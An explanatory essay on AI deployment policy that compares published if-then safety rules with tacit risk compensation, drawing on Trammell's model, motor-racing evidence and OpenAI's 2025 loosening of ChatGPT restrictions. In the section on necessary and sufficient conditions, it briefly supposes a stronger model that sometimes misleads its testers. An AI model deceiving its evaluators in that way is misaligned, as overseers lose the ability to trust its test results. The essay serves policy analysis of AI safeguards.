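# Explicit deployment rules versus tacit risk compensation in AI development

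## What are the two ways of trading safeguards for deployment?

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind train large models and decide when to release them, to whom, and with what protections. A malicious user could use the strongest models to cause severe harm, for example by breaking into computer networks or getting advice on a biological weapon. Developers therefore work on protections, which improve over time. A better protection can make the public safer, but it can also lead a developer to release a model it would otherwise have held back, which offsets some of the added safety. A developer can make this trade without telling anyone, or under a rule it published beforehand. People who study AI policy disagree about whether publishing the rule makes things better or worse.

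Deployment means putting a model to use, whether by selling access to the public or by using it inside the company. The definition includes internal use because a model that does research for its developer can cause harm before any customer uses it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) therefore requires the company to report on the risks of some models it uses only internally, including any that do large-scale research autonomously.

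A safeguard is a measure that lowers the risk from a given model. In October 2024 Anthropic described several it was building: access limits, classifiers (smaller models that screen requests and answers as they appear), slower monitoring of past conversations, and quick fixes for "jailbreaks", which are ways around a model's restrictions. Protecting a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, is also a safeguard, because a thief can use them to undo the model's training to refuse harmful requests. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. A capability threshold is the level of a dangerous ability at which a developer's rule calls for stronger safeguards.

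Risk compensation is an older idea from research on cars. When a safeguard makes an activity safer, people take more risk, which offsets some or all of the safety gain. The economist Sam Peltzman made the best-known case for it in 1975, in *Effects of automobile safety regulation*. Engineering studies implied that annual highway deaths would have been 20 percent higher without legally required safety devices. Peltzman argued that drivers' behaviour had offset this gain almost completely, and that some car occupants had survived at the expense of more pedestrian deaths. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "primitive" and said that his critics accept the basic theory but dispute the size of the offset in particular cases.

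### An imaginary developer

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot with a filter meant to block requests for help with biological weapons, but ten in every hundred get through. The company's engineers then build a filter that lets through only one in every hundred. If the company keeps selling the same model and the number of dangerous requests stays the same, the expected harm from this kind of misuse falls by 90%.

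The company also has a stronger, unreleased model. When this model's advice gets past a filter, it is ten times as likely to lead to an attack as the current model's. Releasing the stronger model behind the better filter therefore returns the expected harm to its original level. If the model were five times as dangerous instead, the harm would be half the original level, and if it were twenty times as dangerous, the harm would double. No real developer can measure these quantities so precisely, but the arithmetic is enough to compare two ways of releasing the model.

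In version A, the company releases the stronger model quietly and mentions the new filter, if at all, as a product improvement. Perhaps nobody at the company thinks of the release as a trade, and managers are just less nervous in the autumn than they were in the spring. This is tacit risk compensation, which no one announces or writes down. An outsider can see that the model is on sale, probe the filter and perhaps find that it leaks, and read any test results the company publishes. She can't find out whether the company released the model because of the filter, or how bad the filter would have had to be for the company to wait. She can call the release reckless, but the company made no promise that she could accuse it of breaking.

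In version B, the company had published an explicit deployment rule a year earlier, stating which safeguards must be in place before it deploys a model with given capabilities. The rule covers any model that can give a person with basic scientific training substantial help towards a biological weapon. The company will not deploy such a model, publicly or internally, until an outside team has tested the filter and found that it blocks at least 99% of dangerous requests. The filter passes, and the company ships the stronger model on the same day as in version A, with the same expected harm.

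The outsider now knows the condition, and she knows that the company chose it before it had this particular model to sell. She can ask for the outside team's result, and if the figure is 96, she can use the company's own text to show that it broke the rule. But the test may not resemble what a determined attacker would do, and the company might have rewritten the rule if the filter had failed. A pass also doesn't show that 99 is good enough. In this example, the company followed its rule exactly, and the public ended up no safer than before anyone improved the filter.

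Version B is also much more precise than most real rules. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the published policies of twelve developers and found many commitments so vague that readers could hardly tell whether a company had kept them.

### If-then commitments

The rule in version B is an if-then commitment: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer will delay if they are not. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, did much of the early work on such commitments. Its *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published in September 2023 when METR was still called ARC Evals, described a policy in which a developer specifies what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue deploying models or making them more capable.

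METR wanted such a policy to have five components. The developer should name the observations that would signal danger (limits) and the protections it needs to contain that danger (protections). It should have procedures for catching early warning signs (evaluation) and be prepared to pause if capabilities advance faster than protections (response). It should also enable others to verify whether it is doing all this (accountability).

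In METR's own example, a developer whose model could help build a biological weapon would need restrictions so reliable that no user, inside or outside the company, could get that help, and security good enough to keep anyone from stealing the weights. Without the restrictions, it could not deploy the model, even internally. Without the security, it would have to protect the weights as well as it could and avoid developing more such models until its security was good enough. A developer that had both could keep deploying, and METR pointed out that the same capabilities would probably bring large benefits, for instance in medical research. The idea therefore included permission to deploy from the beginning, as well as the prohibition.

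Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the idea, explained "if-then commitments" (a phrase he credits to another paper) to a wider audience in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. He calls the capability threshold a "tripwire" and gives a detailed example. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that he has a substantial chance, say above 10 percent, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no relevant expertise. Under this commitment, a developer may deploy a model with this ability only if a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice from it, and may store the model only if terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

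Nobody can test such a threshold conclusively, because that would involve making and releasing the weapon. Testers instead use easier substitutes, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that does badly on these is unlikely to replace an expert adviser, but a good result is less informative. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer, so that the safeguards become compulsory when tests show a model getting near the tripwire.

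Both METR and Karnofsky also allowed for an escape clause, a provision that lets a developer relax its own rule, usually because a rival is proceeding without equal safeguards. As a condition, METR said that a developer invoking the clause should explicitly tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its scaling is no longer safe.

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, usually called a safety framework, in September 2023. According to Anthropic (2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar ones within months. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies by December 2025, including those of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia. METR's index of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed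 Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among the signatories that had not yet produced one. Not every safety framework contains a full if-then commitment. By METR's count, only eight of the twelve had both capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require published frameworks, and the companies keep revising theirs.

### The case for writing the rule down, and the case against

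Supporters of explicit rules can start by assuming that risk compensation will happen anyway. Developers want to release stronger models, better safeguards make them more willing to do it, and no law can stop managers from feeling reassured by those safeguards. If that is right, the only remaining choice is whether others can see the trade. Supporters can then claim three advantages for explicit rules, though a rule can have one without the others.

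A rule is transparent if outsiders can read in advance what the developer regards as enough. *ARC Evals responsible scaling practices*, a forum post, supports METR's proposal partly because commitments help outsiders predict what the companies will do. Outsiders can also object to the threshold before a finished product is waiting to be deployed.

A rule is checkable if outsiders can get evidence that bears on it. Transparency alone doesn't provide that evidence. A company could publish the condition that its filter must stop 99 requests in 100 but withhold every test result. Readers would then know the standard but not whether the model met it. METR included accountability among its five components to deal with this problem.

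A rule is falsifiable if some possible event would show that the developer broke it. Suppose a company promises to weigh risks against benefits before each release and publishes the minutes of the meeting. Anyone can check that the weighing took place, but no release, however dangerous, would contradict the promise. Selling a model with a filter that stops 96 requests in 100 would contradict the rule in version B, and the risk of that embarrassment gives the company a reason to hold back that it lacks in version A. This pressure may also work inside a company. Anthropic reports that it developed more accurate classifiers to comply with its own policy, though this is the company's assessment of itself.

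Opponents can accept all of this and still make two objections to how a written rule affects risk-taking. The first is that the rule legitimizes the risk. If someone complains about the release of a stronger model, a company without a rule has to defend the release on its merits, while a company with one can reply that it followed its policy. That reply sounds respectable even if the policy was a guess. In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, the forum author simeon_c (2023) accused the approach of selling a "rosy and misleading picture" of the risks and of letting companies promise more than they deliver. Because the name "responsible scaling" assumes that the scaling is responsible, simeon_c proposed calling the documents "Voluntary Safety Commitments".

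Opponents also argue that an explicit rule hardens into policy. A manager's private unease can grow overnight and stop a release, but a published threshold is harder to change because the company hires staff and builds tests around it, customers plan on it, and legislators may borrow it. One company's early estimate of tolerable risk could then become the official standard, and new evidence would be less likely to change it. METR and Karnofsky hoped for something close to this, because both saw voluntary rules as prototypes for regulation. METR expected outsiders to insist on higher standards than the developers had set for themselves. Opponents fear that legislators will copy the voluntary rules along with their weaknesses.

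Neither effect necessarily favours recklessness. Paul Christiano, whom METR credits with much of the thinking behind these policies, argued in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that they "legitimize the idea that serious precautions can be necessary", and so make effective regulation easier. By the same logic, a strict rule that became policy would be difficult to weaken. A lot therefore depends on whether policymakers and the public conclude from a published rule that stronger models require serious precautions or that precautions have made stronger models acceptable, and the same document can support both conclusions.

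### Not deploying

Many critics would reject both version A and version B, and have the company install the better filter without releasing the stronger model. In the example, this cuts the expected harm by nine tenths, and the public keeps the whole reduction. Withholding the model from customers but using it for the company's own research would not meet this standard, because internal use is also deployment.

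Some proposals go further and would halt development across the industry. *We're not ready* describes a pause on general improvements in AI beyond the current state of the art, production of the hardware most useful for large training runs, and algorithmic advances that contribute significantly to those improvements. The pause would lift once it was clear how to advance by some amount with negligible catastrophic risk, and would be reinstated before anyone went beyond that amount. The post describes decades of pauses, or of small steps separated by pauses, as plausible.

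The rule in version B looks like an improvement with no downside when compared with version A, because the same model comes out on the same day and outsiders learn more about why. This assumes that the rule does not itself make the release more likely, which opponents suspect it does. The rule looks worse when compared with the third option, not deploying, because it leads to the release of a dangerous model that would otherwise have been withheld, and better information seems a small benefit in exchange.

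METR ran into this problem within weeks. In October 2023 it edited its text after readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate pause, "if it could be achieved globally and reliably". Most of the disagreement is over that proviso. A company that holds back alone gives up the model's benefits and may leave the field to less careful rivals. Anthropic gives this as its reason for dropping its promise to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers do. Version A is the fair comparison if rivals would soon release an equally strong model behind a worse filter, because one company's restraint would then add little safety. But it is too low a standard if governments could hold every developer back at once.

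## How does tacit risk compensation work, and how large is it?

In the example of the imaginary developer, the stronger model was just dangerous enough to cancel the benefit of the better filter, but that result wasn't guaranteed. How much of a safety gain a developer loses by taking more risk depends on what it wants and on how much it was holding back beforehand. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Trammell (2024) built a small mathematical model of this choice for a single AI developer with no rivals and no published rule.

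The accident in Trammell's model is an existential catastrophe, but the same equations would apply to any deployment that might go badly wrong. Trammell mentions a possible example from AI: reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to teach a model how to answer. Because this training makes models more reliable, it may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable models than they otherwise would have.

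### A model with one developer

People outside the company first do an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI system is, how widely it deploys the system, or both. The system either causes a catastrophe or turns out to be safe. Trammell calls the safe outcome survival and gives it the probability

P = e^(−C/S)

where e is about 2.718. If the developer deploys nothing (C = 0), survival is certain. As C rises the probability falls, and it falls more slowly when S is large.

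The developer's payoff is zero in a catastrophe and C + k otherwise. Here k is the value it places on life without the system, and the units of C are chosen to make each one worth one unit of payoff. The developer therefore picks the C that maximizes

P(C + k) = e^(−C/S)(C + k)

Setting the derivative with respect to C to zero gives

e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0

The exponential is never zero, so the bracket must be zero, which gives C = S − k. If S is no larger than k, the developer deploys nothing.

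Suppose k = 1. At S = 1, the developer stays at C = 0 and survival is certain. At S = 2, it chooses C = 1, and the probability of survival is e^(−1/2), or 0.61. At S = 4, it chooses C = 3, and the probability falls to e^(−3/4), or 0.47. As safety work quadruples from S = 1 to S = 4, the chance of catastrophe rises from zero to slightly more than half. If the developer had stayed at C = 1 while S rose from 2 to 4, the probability of survival would have risen from 0.61 to 0.78.

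The developer is acting in its own interest. Its expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.21 and then to 1.89, because it accepts a greater chance of losing everything in return for a better result if things go well. Doubling S would let it double C at the same risk, but it triples C, from 1 to 3. Its best choice always makes C + k equal to S, so when S doubles, C + k must double too. Since k is fixed, the whole increase must come from C.

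The result depends on k. If k = 0, the developer considers life without AI as bad as the catastrophe. It then chooses C = S, and survival stays at 0.37 however much safety work anyone does, so the offset is complete. The offset is also complete at k = 0 under a non-exponential formula, P = 1 − C²/S, where survival stays at two thirds. If k is negative, safety work raises survival. Trammell considers a positive k presumably more typical, which seems right, since a negative k describes people who would rather die than go without AI.

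Trammell also compares the developer to a shopper choosing between carrots and potatoes. If a government pays for better carrot farming, carrots get cheaper, and the shopper may buy more carrots and no more potatoes, or even fewer. In the model, capability corresponds to carrots and survival to potatoes. Safety work means the developer gives up less survival for each unit of capability, so the developer chooses more capability.

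This assumes that the developer chooses C after the safety work is done. If it fixed C first and never revisited it, extra safety work could only help. Developers do revisit C, but usually after a delay, and the public keeps the full benefit of the safety work until then.

### When more capability stops being useful

The developer in this model can always gain from more capability. Real deployments have costs, so at some point a developer would stop adding capability even if safety were no concern. Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on C. With k = 1 and a ceiling of 3, the developer behaves as before until S reaches 4. After that, extra safety work no longer leads it to add capability, so survival recovers.

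| Safety work (S) | Capability, no ceiling | Survival, no ceiling | Capability, ceiling of 3 | Survival, ceiling of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 9 | 0.41 | 3 | 0.74 |
| 30 | 29 | 0.38 | 3 | 0.90 |

With the ceiling, survival falls and then rises as S increases. Aviation probably followed a similar curve. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, almost nobody would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made flying attractive enough for many people to risk it. Later improvements made each flight much safer, and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly. Trammell acknowledges that the sharp turn at S = 4 is unrealistic. In practice, a developer near its ceiling would probably still respond a little to increases in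 S.

Trammell expects safety work to backfire when two conditions hold. The people deciding must prefer going without the system to suffering the catastrophe, and they must be getting far less from the system than they would if safety were no concern. Heroin seems to meet both conditions. Relatively few people use it, largely because it is so dangerous. If someone made it exactly as safe as alcohol, Trammell thinks it would probably become more popular than alcohol and eventually kill more people than either drug does today.

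Almost any developer meets the condition of preferring life to catastrophe, so in practice the extent of offsetting depends on how much safety worries are holding the developer back. Trammell guesses that offsetting is usually only partial, partly because many activities are already close to their maximum level.

### Mistaken beliefs and rivals

Developers can also misjudge how safe their systems are. Suppose a developer always believes that researchers have done twice as much safety work as they really have, and so chooses C = 2S − k. With k = 1 and no ceiling, survival is 0.22 instead of 0.61 at S = 2, and 0.17 instead of 0.47 at S = 4. The misjudgment puts the public in much more danger at every level of S, but survival falls as S rises with or without it.

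Misjudging the improvement itself matters more. Suppose safety work really rises from 2 to 4. If the developer believes safety work has risen to 6, it will choose C = 5, and survival falls to 0.29. If it believes safety work has risen only to 3, it will choose C = 2, and survival stays at 0.61. If it never notices the improvement, it stays at C = 1, and survival rises to 0.78. Trammell therefore advises safety researchers to prefer work whose benefits people underestimate, other things being equal. By this reasoning, secret safety work would be ideal, but it is rarely possible because a developer has to know about a safeguard to install it.

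Most AI developers also have rivals. *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* (Trager, Bova and colleagues, 2022) is an interactive version of a model that includes them. Modeling Cooperation, which built the tool with Trager, explains how it works in *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*. Each company chooses a point on a curve that gives the best performance available at each level of safety. A safety breakthrough shifts the curve, so a company that keeps its performance the same becomes safer. But it can instead trade that added safety for performance and pull ahead of its rivals, who can do the same. The companies may end up deploying systems as risky as those they had before the breakthrough.

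Competition strengthens the effect because a small lead may decide who wins, so a little extra performance is worth a lot of extra risk. Modeling Cooperation adds that emerging technologies are prone to risk compensation when the developer doesn't bear all the harm it causes, and when there is no regulation. The exception is a company already at its performance boundary, where further gains would be too expensive. It can't trade the added safety for more performance, so a safeguard reduces the risk.

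Trammell guesses that offsetting is usually partial, but takes very seriously the chance that safety work increases risk overall. Modeling Cooperation calls this highly unlikely in practice, because it requires a particular formula for who wins the race and a safety improvement that works at every level of performance. Trammell's formula comes close to assuming the second condition, since doubling S halves C/S however large C is. Many real safeguards are less general. A filter tuned to today's model may do little for a much stronger one, in which case it gives the developer less reason to release the stronger model. A backfire therefore seems unlikely for ordinary safeguards, but this reasoning doesn't cover a general method for controlling very capable systems.

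The size of the effect also depends on who receives the help. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models competitors that divide their spending between safety and performance. It found that subsidizing a competitor only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals often makes a disaster more likely. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models companies that build general-purpose AI and specialists that adapt it. It found that a weak safety standard for the specialists alone can similarly backfire.

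Competition can also favor safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) considers a provider that sells access to a model to other firms, which bear costs when the model is unsafe and will pay more for a safer one. More competition among those firms generally leads to more investment in safety. However, competition among a provider's customers differs from a race between developers to build the strongest model.

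### Measurements from roads and racetracks

These models show what could happen under given assumptions. The best evidence for the size of the effect comes from driving, where people had noticed the mechanism long before Peltzman. *User Responses to Changes in Traffic Systems* (1991), a chapter from a book on traffic safety, quotes an argument from the late 1930s that better brakes don't by themselves make driving safer. Drivers soon learn the new stopping distance and leave the same relative margin as before, without necessarily deciding to take more risk.

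Peltzman's estimate of an almost complete offset is at the high end of estimates. Critics attacked both his data and his analysis (Building Speed, *NASCAR Drivers’ Risky Behavior and the Peltzman Effect*, 2015). National accident figures also reflect changes in weather, drinking, car types and seat belt use, so it is difficult to isolate how drivers responded to a safety rule.

Stock car racing avoids many of these problems because the cars are similar, the organizers require safety equipment, and the drivers are all highly skilled. Sobel and Nesbit (2007), in *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly*, used records from NASCAR, the main American stock car racing body. Sobel told Insurance Journal, in *Auto Safety Backfires at NASCAR, Says Professor* (2007), that they could in effect test how the same drivers behaved on the same tracks, in the same weather, as their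 cars became safer. According to Building Speed, the study covered 1972 to 1993, and its main result was about 2 percent more reckless driving for a 10 percent improvement in safety.

Total injuries still fell, according to a passage from the paper reproduced in *Safer Cars and NASCAR* (2010). Suppose a 10 percent improvement means a 10 percent lower chance of injury in each accident, and 2 percent more reckless driving means 2 percent more accidents. Injuries would then fall by about 8 percent, and the extra accidents would offset roughly a fifth of the gain.

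Pope and Tollison (2010), in *Rubbin' Is Racin'*, used data on individual races to study a major safety rule that required drivers to wear a head-and-neck restraint. They found more accidents and a greater risk to spectators and pit crews. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* quotes their finding that the rule almost completely eliminated serious injuries to drivers. Most of the protection therefore went to the drivers, while some of the added danger fell on people who had no say in how fast anyone drove. This is worrying for AI, because a developer that releases a riskier model also passes much of the danger to other people.

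Formula One is a case of full offsetting. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimated that safety changes between 1963 and 1973 left the number of driver casualties unchanged on average. Drivers responded more strongly to changes in the chance that an accident would kill them.

Evidence from car racing probably overstates risk compensation in most activities. Racing drivers give up a lot by holding back for safety, because going slightly faster can win the race, whereas commuters gain only a few minutes by speeding. Trammell reports that many studies outside racing, including some follow-ups to Peltzman, found little or no compensation. Modeling Cooperation says that compensation usually reduces but does not eliminate the benefits of safety technologies such as seat belts and bicycle helmets. A partial offset is therefore the sensible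 default assumption. AI developers may resemble racing drivers more than commuters, which is a reason to expect a larger offset, but Trammell knew of no attempt to measure it for catastrophic risks from AI.

### Are developers holding anything back?

A reader of Trammell's post objected that risk compensation requires "meaningful restraint", meaning that people achieve much less than they could because they are worried about safety. The reader didn't think this was happening in AI in 2024 and thought it might never happen. A developer already going as fast as it can won't speed up when given a better safeguard, so in that case safety work is simply good.

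Trammell mostly agreed about 2024, but thought there was a good chance this would change. The AI systems of the time were neither very capable nor very dangerous, so safety concerns were only a small burden on their developers. If a future system offered enormous benefits but also a large risk of disaster, a developer might hold it back, and a new safeguard could then lead the developer to release it.

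An awkward consequence of this objection, according to Modeling Cooperation, is that a safeguard helps most reliably when the company using it doesn't care much about safety, because that company is already at its performance boundary. A somewhat cautious company has been holding back some performance, and a small improvement in safety may lead it to stop. The cautious company was still safer to begin with, but the offset should grow as developers become more worried about their own models.

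The reader added that even if developers generally showed restraint, the greatest danger might come from whichever one underestimated the risk and went ahead. Much safety research helps developers reach a shared view of the dangers, and this could reduce risk even where compensation is strong. Trammell welcomed the point and gave the example of tests for dangerous abilities, which inform developers without making the systems themselves safer.

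### Why silent offsetting is hard to prove

Suppose a developer installs a better filter in March and releases a stronger model in September. A critic says the filter led to the release, while the company says it had always planned to release the model in September. An outsider has little evidence to tell who is right.

Risk compensation is hard to measure partly because it is delayed. Drivers take time to notice that their cars are safer and change their habits, and Trammell thinks a study done too soon can miss the response. Similarly, a safety researcher who sees no change a month after publishing a paper can't conclude that the paper had no effect on deployment. By the time a stronger model appears, the developer has usually changed many other things too, which makes the paper's effect hard to isolate.

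A tacit trade also has no stated trigger, so an outsider can't see when the condition is met, and there may never have been such a moment. Finally, nobody can observe what the company would have done without the filter, because a developer releases a given model only once, whereas Sobel and Nesbit could compare many races under different safety conditions.

Because of these problems, a critic can describe almost any release that follows a new safeguard as risk compensation, and a company can deny it just as easily. Trammell's model can't be used to settle such cases, because no one can measure C, S or k for a real company.

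### Altman's announcement

Occasionally an executive publicly acknowledges part of the trade. On October 14, 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for users' mental health, which had made it less useful and enjoyable for many people without such problems. Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had now mitigated the serious mental health issues and had new tools, so it could "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". He said ChatGPT would get more personality within weeks and verified adults would get erotica in December.

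This is almost a textbook case of risk compensation, because Altman gave a safeguard as the reason for loosening a restriction. But the reasoning was partly tacit, since he didn't say how much mitigation was enough or what result would have kept the restrictions in place. Keegan noted in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* that Altman had announced a 120-day plan for new protections only a little over a month earlier.

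Steven Adler used to lead product safety at OpenAI, which banned erotic uses of its models after his team found in 2021 that a customer's role-playing game was generating sexual stories, some involving children. GMX quotes Adler asking what basis the public had, other than the company's word, for believing that OpenAI had fixed the problems. In a New York Times essay, which the Indian newspaper DT Next reprinted as *Moral hazard*, he called for regular public reports on mental health risks, perhaps every quarter.

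On October 27, thirteen days after Altman's post, OpenAI published some evidence in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The company estimated that its updated model's responses fell short of OpenAI's standards 65 to 80 percent less often across several areas of mental health. On difficult test conversations about mental health, automated graders scored the new model at 92 percent and the previous version at 27 percent. Clinicians found that the new model gave 39 to 52 percent fewer undesired answers than the older GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time.

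OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07 percent of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Adler objected that the company gave no earlier rates, so readers couldn't tell whether things were improving. His objection applies to these user figures, but OpenAI did compare the model's answers with those of earlier versions, and the comparisons are reasonable evidence that the safeguard had improved.

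The test results are much weaker evidence that it was safe to relax the restrictions. The tests measured how the model answered people in distress, and none of the published results covered what would happen once it also offered erotica. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* carries a news report that OpenAI intended to ask a new council of outside experts about this. The same report describes users who found the safer model cold and felt that they had lost a friend. OpenAI therefore had a commercial reason to loosen the restrictions whether or not the safeguards had improved, and outsiders can't tell how much each of these factors influenced the decision.

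Only part of the plan went ahead. Users got a choice of personalities, including "friendly" and "quirky". OpenAI delayed the erotica twice, then shelved it indefinitely in March 2026 after staff, advisers and investors objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that the company wanted to research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. The feature still had no launch date in September 2026, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

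OpenAI worried, among other things, that minors would get access. Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's predictions of users' ages were wrong more than 10 percent of the time. Altman had promised erotica only to verified adults, and the error rate bears directly on whether OpenAI could keep that promise. His claim about mental health couldn't be checked against a figure in the same way, because he never said what "mitigated" meant.

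## What changes when the permission is written down?

A published rule can define in advance what a word like Altman's "mitigated" has to mean, but that doesn't necessarily make the public safer. Adding a rule to Trammell's model gives a rough idea of what it can and can't do. The rule below is hypothetical and isn't part of Trammell's work.

Suppose the developer has announced that it won't go above C = 1 until safety work reaches S = 4. Everything else is as before, with k = 1 and more capability always useful. Within the rule, the developer still picks the C with the highest expected payoff.

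| Safety work (S) | Capability, no rule | Survival, no rule | Capability, with rule | Survival, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 2 | 0.51 | 1 | 0.72 |
| Just under 4 | Just under 3 | 0.47 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 3 | 0.47 |

Up to S = 2, the rule makes no difference, because the developer wouldn't want to go above C = 1 anyway. Between S = 2 and S = 4, the rule holds C at 1. At S = 3, for example, a developer with no rule chooses C = 2 and survival is e^(−2/3), or 0.51, while a developer with the rule stays at C = 1 and survival is e^(−1/3), or 0.72. The public keeps the whole benefit of the extra safety work while C is held at 1, and survival climbs to about 0.78 as S approaches 4. When S reaches 4, the rule lifts, C jumps from 1 to 3, and survival drops to 0.47.

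A developer with no rule is also at 0.47 by then, having dropped there gradually. The rule delays the offset until it lifts, and the offset then happens all at once, which makes the rule look like the cause. If the developer keeps choosing the C that suits it best after the rule lifts, the public is never worse off with the rule than without it, at any value of S. Anyone who argues that written rules increase risk therefore also has to claim that the rule changes what the developer does after meeting the condition.

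This could happen if the rule has a second tier. Suppose that once S reaches 4, the cap rises from 1 to 4. A developer that weighs the risk for itself still stops at C = 3. But if its managers have come to treat the rule as their only limit, they go to C = 4, and the chance of survival falls to e^(−1), or 0.37. This is a mistake even by the developer's own standards, because its expected payoff is 1.84 instead of 1.89. The company probably wouldn't notice such a small loss, but the chance of catastrophe rises by about ten percentage points.

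Setting a stricter condition doesn't always help. If the rule holds until S = 12, survival rises to 0.92 and then falls to 0.40, so the public is safer for longer but ends up at greater risk. If the developer has no use for anything above C = 3, survival falls only to 0.78. Whether a condition is strict enough therefore depends on what the developer will release after meeting it. A rule could account for this by tying the cap to the amount of safety work. With C limited to a quarter of S, survival never falls below 0.78, although the developer eventually offsets every further safety gain.

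The model's most important omission is the effect of the rule on safety work. S is set from outside the model, so the developer can only wait for it to rise. A real developer can do safety work itself, and the rule gives it a reason to. At S = 3.9, the last step to S = 4 raises the payoff by only 0.04 for a developer with no rule, but by 0.34 for one that the rule still holds at C = 1. Anthropic calls this kind of pressure a "forcing function" and counts it as a past success of its policy, explaining that safety work can otherwise conflict with "immediate competitive and commercial priorities". If the effect is large, a rule could bring safeguards forward by months or years, and the model leaves out the rule's main benefit.

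The model also assumes that everyone knows S exactly. If the developer believed that S had reached 4 when it was really 3, it would lift the rule and choose C = 3, and survival would again be 0.37. The model also leaves out rivals and the possibility that the developer rewrites the rule.

### Necessary and sufficient conditions

The two developers who reached S = 4 understood the same rule differently. One took it as a restriction, meaning that the safeguards were necessary for deployment to be allowed, while the other took it as a licence, meaning that they were sufficient.

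A theatre with a sign reading "No admission without a ticket" has announced a restriction. It can still turn away a ticket-holder who is drunk, or close for the night because of a fire. If the sign reads "All ticket-holders admitted", the theatre has issued a licence, and the drunk has grounds for complaint. But the theatre can still let in people without tickets.

A restriction only forbids deploying a model without the safeguards, so a company could comply with it and never release anything. A licence permits deploying a model that has the safeguards. If the company promised nothing else, it could also release a model without them and not break its word. A rule can be both a restriction and a licence, in which case the company may deploy if and only if the safeguards are in place.

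The difference matters when someone has a reason against deployment that the rule doesn't mention. Suppose the imaginary company's filter passes its test, but an engineer notices that the stronger model sometimes misleads its testers. If the rule is a restriction, passing the test removes one obstacle to release, and the engineer's worry remains as another. Under a licence, the company has already decided that the filter is enough, so the burden of proof shifts from the people who want to release the model to the engineer, who has to argue for an exception to official policy.

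### Why a restriction sounds like a licence

People often infer more from a conditional sentence than it logically implies. Someone who hears "If Alex comes to the party, Chris comes too" will probably conclude that Chris will stay away if Alex does, although the sentence doesn't rule out Chris coming alone. Linguists call this conditional perfection. It has attracted a lot of attention since a 1971 paper by Geis and Zwicky, according to *Probabilistic modeling of rational communication with conditionals* (2021), which uses the party example.

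A restriction can be misread as permission if a listener takes "if" to mean "if and only if". A company that announces "If the safeguards are missing, we will not deploy" has made no promise about what it will do when they are present, but such a listener will also hear "and if they are present, we will".

Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, measured how often people make this kind of inference. Their final sample was 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish. In a typical item, participants read that nobody had mowed the lawn and that Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€". They then typed whether, based on Mary's words, Paul got the money. Strictly speaking, they couldn't know, because Paul might have earned €50 some other way. On average, more than 88 percent of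 answers fitted the perfected reading, in which Paul gets the money only if he mows. An earlier study by Evcen and Barner found about 82 percent among English speakers.

A common explanation is that listeners assume the speaker has mentioned every condition that matters. If there were another way to earn the €50, Mary would have said so. Readers of a safety framework could likewise assume that the company would have listed any other grounds for holding a model back. A long, detailed list probably encourages this assumption because it looks complete.

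People don't always make this inference. Morosi and colleagues also used sentences such as "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", and told participants that John wasn't hungry. In about 57 percent of answers, participants concluded that the pizza was there anyway. People are less inclined to read "if" as "only if" when the two halves of the sentence have no obvious connection. Safeguards and deployment are clearly connected, so people will probably read a safety rule more like the lawn example than the pizza one.

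There is also some evidence that people more often read "if" as "only if" when a sentence states a permission. *Human Conditional Reasoning in Answer Set Programming* (2023) cites psychological studies in which people more often rephrased "p if q" as "p only if q" when the sentence stated a permission or an obligation.

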